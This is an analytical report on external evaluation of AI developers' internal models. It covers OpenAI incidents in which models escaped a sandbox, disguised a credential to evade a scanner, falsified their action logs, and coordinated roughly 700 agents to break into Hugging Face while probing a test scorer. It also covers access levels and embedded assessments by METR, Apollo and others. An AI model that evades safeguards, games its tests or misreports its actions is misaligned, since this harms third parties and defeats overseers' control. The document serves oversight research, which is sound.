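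In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked this, the model disguised a login credential to get past it. It wrote openly about this in its reasoning and its comments to the user.

Earlier OpenAI models had usually given up when the sandbox stopped them, so testing one of them for escape attempts would have given a reassuring result that did not apply to the new model. But OpenAI had access to the new model and still missed the behaviour. It attributes this partly to the length of the runs, since evaluations designed for shorter tasks can miss what a model does over hours or days.

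Premise 2 therefore did not hold even for the evaluator with the best possible access. An outsider given the same model would also have needed the time and budget for long runs.

The known harm was small. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, though other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts. The submission was public, but an outside reader would have had little reason to suspect that a model had escaped a sandbox to post it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. By that count, the escape came before the mathematical result was announced, and the announcement did not mention any misbehaviour.

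OpenAI then trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions and can pause the run. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, which is only weak evidence that a similar mistake would be harmless.

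OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The statement covered staff use of long-horizon models, and the new safeguards did not extend to OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The same day, OpenAI's security team found evidence that agents in those evaluations had broken into another company. An outsider might have taken the 20 July statement to mean that OpenAI had its internal agents under control.

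### What METR had claimed about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. METR had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon, but judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

The break-in does not contradict either conclusion. METR had not claimed that the model was unable to hack into a company, or that OpenAI's test environments could contain it. Its report also did not assess how large groups of agents would behave together, or the other models OpenAI was running. METR had focused on capability and considered alignment a less important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, but it did warn that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour.

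In its system card of 9 July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and described corresponding safeguards. A careful reader would have expected the model to be dangerous without those safeguards, but could not have known that OpenAI was already running it without them, alongside a model that no outsider had tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software using a specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

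Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Others used an internal research model of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used this model for research. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model", but corrected this a week later, saying the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

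The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and left messages for one another in a shared software service. METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories.

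Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents running on yet another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, had used material that earlier agents left behind.

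The agents were trying to pass their test. In July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions, but METR later investigated and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the string of text they needed to submit, but acted on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

Apparently impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The unsolved tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help outside the test, whereas evaluators usually worry that such tasks make a model look weaker than it is.

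### Where the inference failed

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The split depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it does not show that the internal model was 19 times as likely to misbehave. An evaluator who had tested only Sol would still have missed the model responsible for most of the damage. Since the two models were similar in size, the evaluator could not have inferred the difference in their training from how much computing went into each.

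Testing Sol was still relevant because agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data into a public dataset.

Groups of agents were another problem for premise 2. METR's June evaluation used a scaffold for individual software tasks, whereas these agents divided up the work and passed on what they learned. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have, although METR did not run experiments to confirm this.

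The missing safeguards made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the scaffold and system prompt of the public ChatGPT could reduce that rate by more than a factor of 100. If an outsider had tested the public configuration 1,000 times on comparable tasks without seeing a failure, they could have used the 3/n rule to rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. But if the internal configuration failed 100 times as often, its failure rate could still have been as high as 30%.

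Premise 4 failed because OpenAI had removed safeguards that a "High" rating called for in public use, and the sandbox was not strong enough to replace them. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove them, which was to measure the models' full hacking ability, but doing so made the evaluation one of the riskiest internal uses of the models. Outsiders who estimate internal risk therefore have to include the developer's own tests, even when staff do not use a model for anything else.

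METR's June report included the reassuring fact that OpenAI monitored its internal deployments extensively and had detected misbehaviour. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. METR's statement was accurate, but it did not cover all internal activity.

Staff had already seen some of the warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 26 June, the day METR published its report, agents gained administrator access to the shared software service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the run.

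OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied in detail. An alert also has to lead someone to stop the agents, and the June alert did not.

### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had disabled and encrypted the internal model, so the investigators could not query it. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to ask for the data they wanted.

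OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about gaps, it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, and the investigators estimated that they captured a little over 90% of activity on the main message board. The transcripts are a strong basis for describing what happened, though in about 7% of them agents had falsified some records of their own actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

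There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no clear case of lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

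The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR reported no other important redactions beyond those it noted. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting such investigations had affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

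As a result, outsiders know a lot about what the internal model did in one week but little about what it could do in general. No independent evaluator has published a capability score for it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Why three failures do not give a failure rate

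Both OpenAI cases are public because something went wrong, and Mythos Preview attracted attention because its abilities were unusual. People rarely publish a report when an outsider's estimate of an internal model turns out to be right. Suppose 10 out of 100 such estimates are wrong, and the public later learns the truth about three of the wrong ones and one of the 90 correct ones. Three quarters of the known cases would then be wrong estimates, although the real error rate is 10%.

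At least one earlier estimate held up fairly well. METR assessed four developers in February and March and concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. In July, the agents acted without permission for days, and OpenAI shut down the evaluation soon after it understood what was happening. However, its staff had already investigated related activity in June and early July without recognising how serious it was.

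Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A high cybersecurity rating, frequent cheating and strange messages between agents now seem to point to the break-in, but similar signs may have appeared in many evaluations that ended harmlessly. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, even one of the investigators says the attack was a surprise.

Other failures may have stayed secret. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, even the Hugging Face break-in seemingly did not meet the definition of a reportable incident in the California, New York or Illinois laws. A developer may have no legal duty to tell anyone about a less visible failure that never affects another company. These three cases can therefore show how the inference fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

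## How much uncertainty each kind of access removes

An outsider estimating an internal model's ability has to combine the tested model's score with guesses about how much the developer's models have improved since that model and how much more its staff get out of them than outside testers do. Some kinds of access make the score more reliable, and others replace a guess with a fact. A worked example can only illustrate which kinds matter most, because its ranges for lead time and configuration are assumptions.

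### A combined estimate for one model

On METR's January 2026 task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Suppose Anthropic's best internal model was two to four months ahead, time horizons were growing at one of METR's three published rates, and the internal configuration made the time horizon up to twice as long. The growth factor comes from the projection formula in the section on lead time, with 30-day months.

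| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured time horizon | 170 minutes | 320 minutes | 729 minutes |
| Lead time | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Doubling time | 196.5 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| Growth over the lead time | 1.24 times | 1.61 times | 2.55 times |
| Gain from the configuration | 1 time | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Estimated internal time horizon | 3.5 hours | 12 hours | 62 hours |

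The bottom row multiplies the measured time horizon by the growth and the configuration gain. Its low and high values are too pessimistic as a range, because every error would have to point in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the outsider can combine them on a logarithmic scale:

total error = √(a² + b² + c²)

Here a, b and c are the distances of the measurement, the growth and the configuration gain from their central values, in doublings. The upward distances are 1.19, 0.66 and 0.51 doublings, which combine to 1.45 doublings, or a factor of 2.7. The downward distances combine to 1.10 doublings, or a factor of 2.1. The range is therefore about 6 to 33 hours.

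The next table shows how the range would change if the outsider learned one of the quantities exactly and it turned out to have its central value:

| What the outsider knows exactly | Range in hours | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of the quantities | 5.6 to 33 | 5.9 |
| Lead time | 5.8 to 30 | 5.3 |
| Gain from the configuration | 6.1 to 31 | 5.1 |
| Lead time and doubling time | 5.9 to 29 | 5.0 |
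| The tested model's time horizon | 7.8 to 21 | 2.7 |

The test's own error is the largest, and because the errors are squared before they are added, it makes up most of the total. If a developer disclosed the exact day its staff first used its best model, this range would therefore narrow very little. An evaluator can narrow it more by building better tests, which requires no access. On METR's older task suite, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 11 times the bottom. On the January suite, which has more long tasks, it is about 4 times the bottom.

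The result is different for an outsider who only wants to know how much better the internal model is than the public one, because much of the test's error affects both models in the same way and largely cancels out. In the example, the internal model's time horizon would be 1.5 to 4 times as long as the tested model's. Knowing the lead time would narrow this range to 1.6 to 3.4 times, and also knowing the doubling time would narrow it to 1.6 to 3.2 times. Knowing the date of first use therefore helps more with comparing two models than with checking an absolute capability threshold.

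### What the calculation leaves out

The range of 6 to 33 hours is too narrow to trust, for at least three reasons.

The errors may be correlated. If the evaluator gave the model too few tokens, the model's score is too low, and staff with a larger token budget will also gain more than expected. Both errors then cause the evaluator to underestimate the internal model. The more strongly the errors are correlated, the closer the true range is to 3.5 to 62 hours.

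Scores can also be off by more than their statistical error. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted cheating. That is a factor of more than 20, several times wider than the range in the example.

Finally, the calculation assumes that one of three past growth rates still holds inside the company. The formula doesn't account for a break in that trend or for misleading scores, although access to the developer is most useful for detecting these two problems.

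### Three levels of access to a model

In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues separate what an evaluator can do with a model from what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. They then define three access levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | Where it might be suitable |
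|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also examine all internal activity and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

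AL1 can reduce several of the errors. With enough runs, an evaluator can average out luck on individual attempts. Access to a helpful-only version removes some of the guesswork about configuration. Reading the chain of thought can reveal that a score is misleading, though this did not make METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable.

At AL2, the token probabilities make a measurement less noisy. An evaluator can ask a multiple-choice question once and see, for example, that the model gave the right answer a 30% chance. Without the probabilities, they would have to ask the question many times to estimate that figure. This is useful on short questions, but it would do little to reduce the uncertainty in a time horizon estimate, where much of the error comes from which tasks are in the suite.

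The argument for AL3 is that some abilities stay hidden no matter how many prompts evaluators try. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which evaluators who could see a model's internal activity attacked it more effectively than those who could only query it. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment, however, evaluators trusted one sandbagging model after examining its internal activity, and detected the sandbagging only by fine-tuning the model. Permission to fine-tune is therefore probably the most valuable part of AL3, at least with current interpretability methods.

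More access also gives evaluators more to leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can see token probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. They suggest temporary accounts, records of everything evaluators do, and interfaces that let evaluators run a fixed set of analyses without holding the model's parameters. These precautions take up the developer's staff time, and a developer may have few people with the experience to set them up.

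All three levels describe access to whichever model the developer provides. An evaluator could have AL3 access to the chatbot's checkpoint for a month and still not know that the coding agent had switched to a better checkpoint.

### METR's tests of internal models at four developers

An evaluator who can test the internal checkpoint itself no longer has to guess about growth. In the worked example this barely narrows the range, because the test has its own error, which is likely to be larger for a stronger model. The main benefit is that the evaluator measures the new model directly, so a break in the trend can no longer go unnoticed.

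METR first tested internal models at several companies at once in February and March 2026. According to METR's progress report for March to June, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models. METR also used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some such tasks that would take people weeks.

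To assess the agents' motives, METR relied mainly on incidents of misbehaviour. It collected them from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own tests, and rated each for how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how much it tried to hide. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure how often a model misbehaves, which was sensible because a model may recognise such a benchmark. An outsider with only an API could not have made the same choice, because the most telling incidents happen inside companies.

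METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it conclude, without the caveats its earlier work needed, that internal agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", so direct testing removed the need to guess about lead time only until the companies' next models arrived.

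Because the assessment covered companies rather than a product launch, METR could repeat it at regular intervals. METR thinks this is much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at launch.

### A closer look at Anthropic's progress

METR lists a second exercise, for August to October 2026. The dates match an assessment of Anthropic alone, which METR published on 5 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR mainly wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

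Internal scores can reveal a change in trend that public data can hide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had seen scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone with only the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to sustain.

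The figure does not fit directly into the worked example because the index is not a time horizon. If growth in time horizons had sped up by the same factor, the central doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69, and the central estimate would rise from 12 hours to about 18. Learning the exact lead time would change an outsider's estimate by less than this.

The access also affected METR's view of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

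Readers outside METR learned much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate, and readers can't find out whether one would.

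Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk that worries METR. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one for withholding the date staff first used a model or the share of agents' work that people review, since neither would teach a competitor how to train a better model.

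### What embedded assessors can check

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. It mostly helps estimate the terms in the expected-harm formula that no test of a model can measure, which are the number of runs, the share of failures that get past the safeguards and the damage each of those failures can do. In the running example, an embedded assessor could look up what the coding agent has permission to change, try to get past its monitors and read the records of who approved its code.

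Such an assessor can also check statements instead of trusting them. In the earlier example of a statement with even odds of being true, checking it would move the evaluator's confidence from 77.5% to either 95% or 60%. Either figure is a better basis for a decision, even though the evaluator may end up less confident.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. They say assessors should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and that a developer that refuses a request for information should explain why. They also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board.

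A short visit is less useful because a developer's internal models change quickly. Anthropic finished training three internal models in about four months in 2026. At that pace, an assessor who stayed six weeks might see only one of them, and staff could be using the next by the time the report came out.

### The first pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitored its internal agents. Their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was separate but overlapped with this review. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. The researchers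 found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched these in its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently whether it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether a topic missing from the summary was unimportant, unexamined or removed. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future assessments.

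### Anthropic's arrangements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. A month later, Anthropic had begun giving METR what it describes as employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

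Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The restriction on architecture could matter, because METR relied on architectural information in the spring exercise when it judged that monitors reading a model's chain of thought were likely to work. Without that information, METR would have to rely on behavioural tests or Anthropic's assurances to make the same judgement about a new model.

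Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The non-profit SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information, can publish without approval, and have the same right as METR to dispute redactions.

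Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation but says pooled or government funding would be better.

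McCandlish says the November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project that began well before the embedded arrangement. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report. The written terms of the embedded arrangement give Anthropic a narrower right to redact. They will be tested the first time METR wants to publish something that Anthropic considers both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

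### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements for four organisations to work on different questions.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last two are about the internal configuration, which an outsider with only API access cannot test.

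METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did and choose its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, will go ahead only if the two organisations agree on its scope.

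Transluce, a research organisation, will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Its team will work on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies models' internal activity. Its role is closer to technical help than to independent assessment. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and although it plans to publish some findings, its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

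The terms differ most in what evaluators may tell the public:

| Arrangement | Scope | What the evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Monitoring of internal agents | A broad summary, with redactions they could not independently disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Risks, incidents and practices | Findings without a veto, with narrow redactions they can dispute publicly |
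| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risk | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether monitors would notice | Two reports, with an account of how any redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, but no results on models used only internally |

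OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish information from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but if an employee contradicts the company and no document settles the matter, readers will learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

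The restriction on Transluce is the most serious one in the table for estimating internal capability, because outsiders already have some evidence about public models and most need results for internal ones.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed having staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can leak information unintentionally, because they cannot forget how one company solved a problem when they advise the next.

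Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for querying public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

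Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site reduces this danger, because a company can control its own rooms and computers better than a remote connection. They accept that evaluators on site will also see more secrets by accident. Their remedies include supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor. OpenAI's pilot already used several such precautions. Security is a good reason to supervise evaluators on site but a poor reason to require company approval of their reports, since none of these precautions requires the company to control what evaluators conclude.

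Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

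### Whether the evaluators are independent

A developer that can choose its evaluators can stop inviting them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off, whether or not anybody says so. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

Payment can also make an evaluator dependent on the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Unlike METR, Accenture takes payment for its assessments. A large consultancy can survive the loss of one client, but the people running the evaluation may still want to keep the contract.

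Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knows that nobody reads the coding agent's changes may decide not to contact the team.

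thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, who had watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. Balesni has reason to be critical of the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar complaints about the agreements, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the main facts they rely on come from the published terms, which anyone can read.

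OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. The terms have improved since the summer pilot, when evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own. But without a standard, further improvements depend on the company's consent.

More basically, evaluators may have nothing definite to verify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, checkable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She thinks the field will not learn which safety standards work if those standards have to rest on the private judgement of a few people with access. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name. Six weeks later,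 METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the key evidence hidden.

Private access is still useful despite her argument. METR learned that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which outsiders could not have established from public models, and it was able to publish that number. Developers could remove more of the public's uncertainty by regularly releasing a few figures, such as the score of their best internal model on a shared benchmark, the date staff first used it and the number of agents running. An embedded assessor could confirm the figures, and readers would not need to see the code or training methods behind them.
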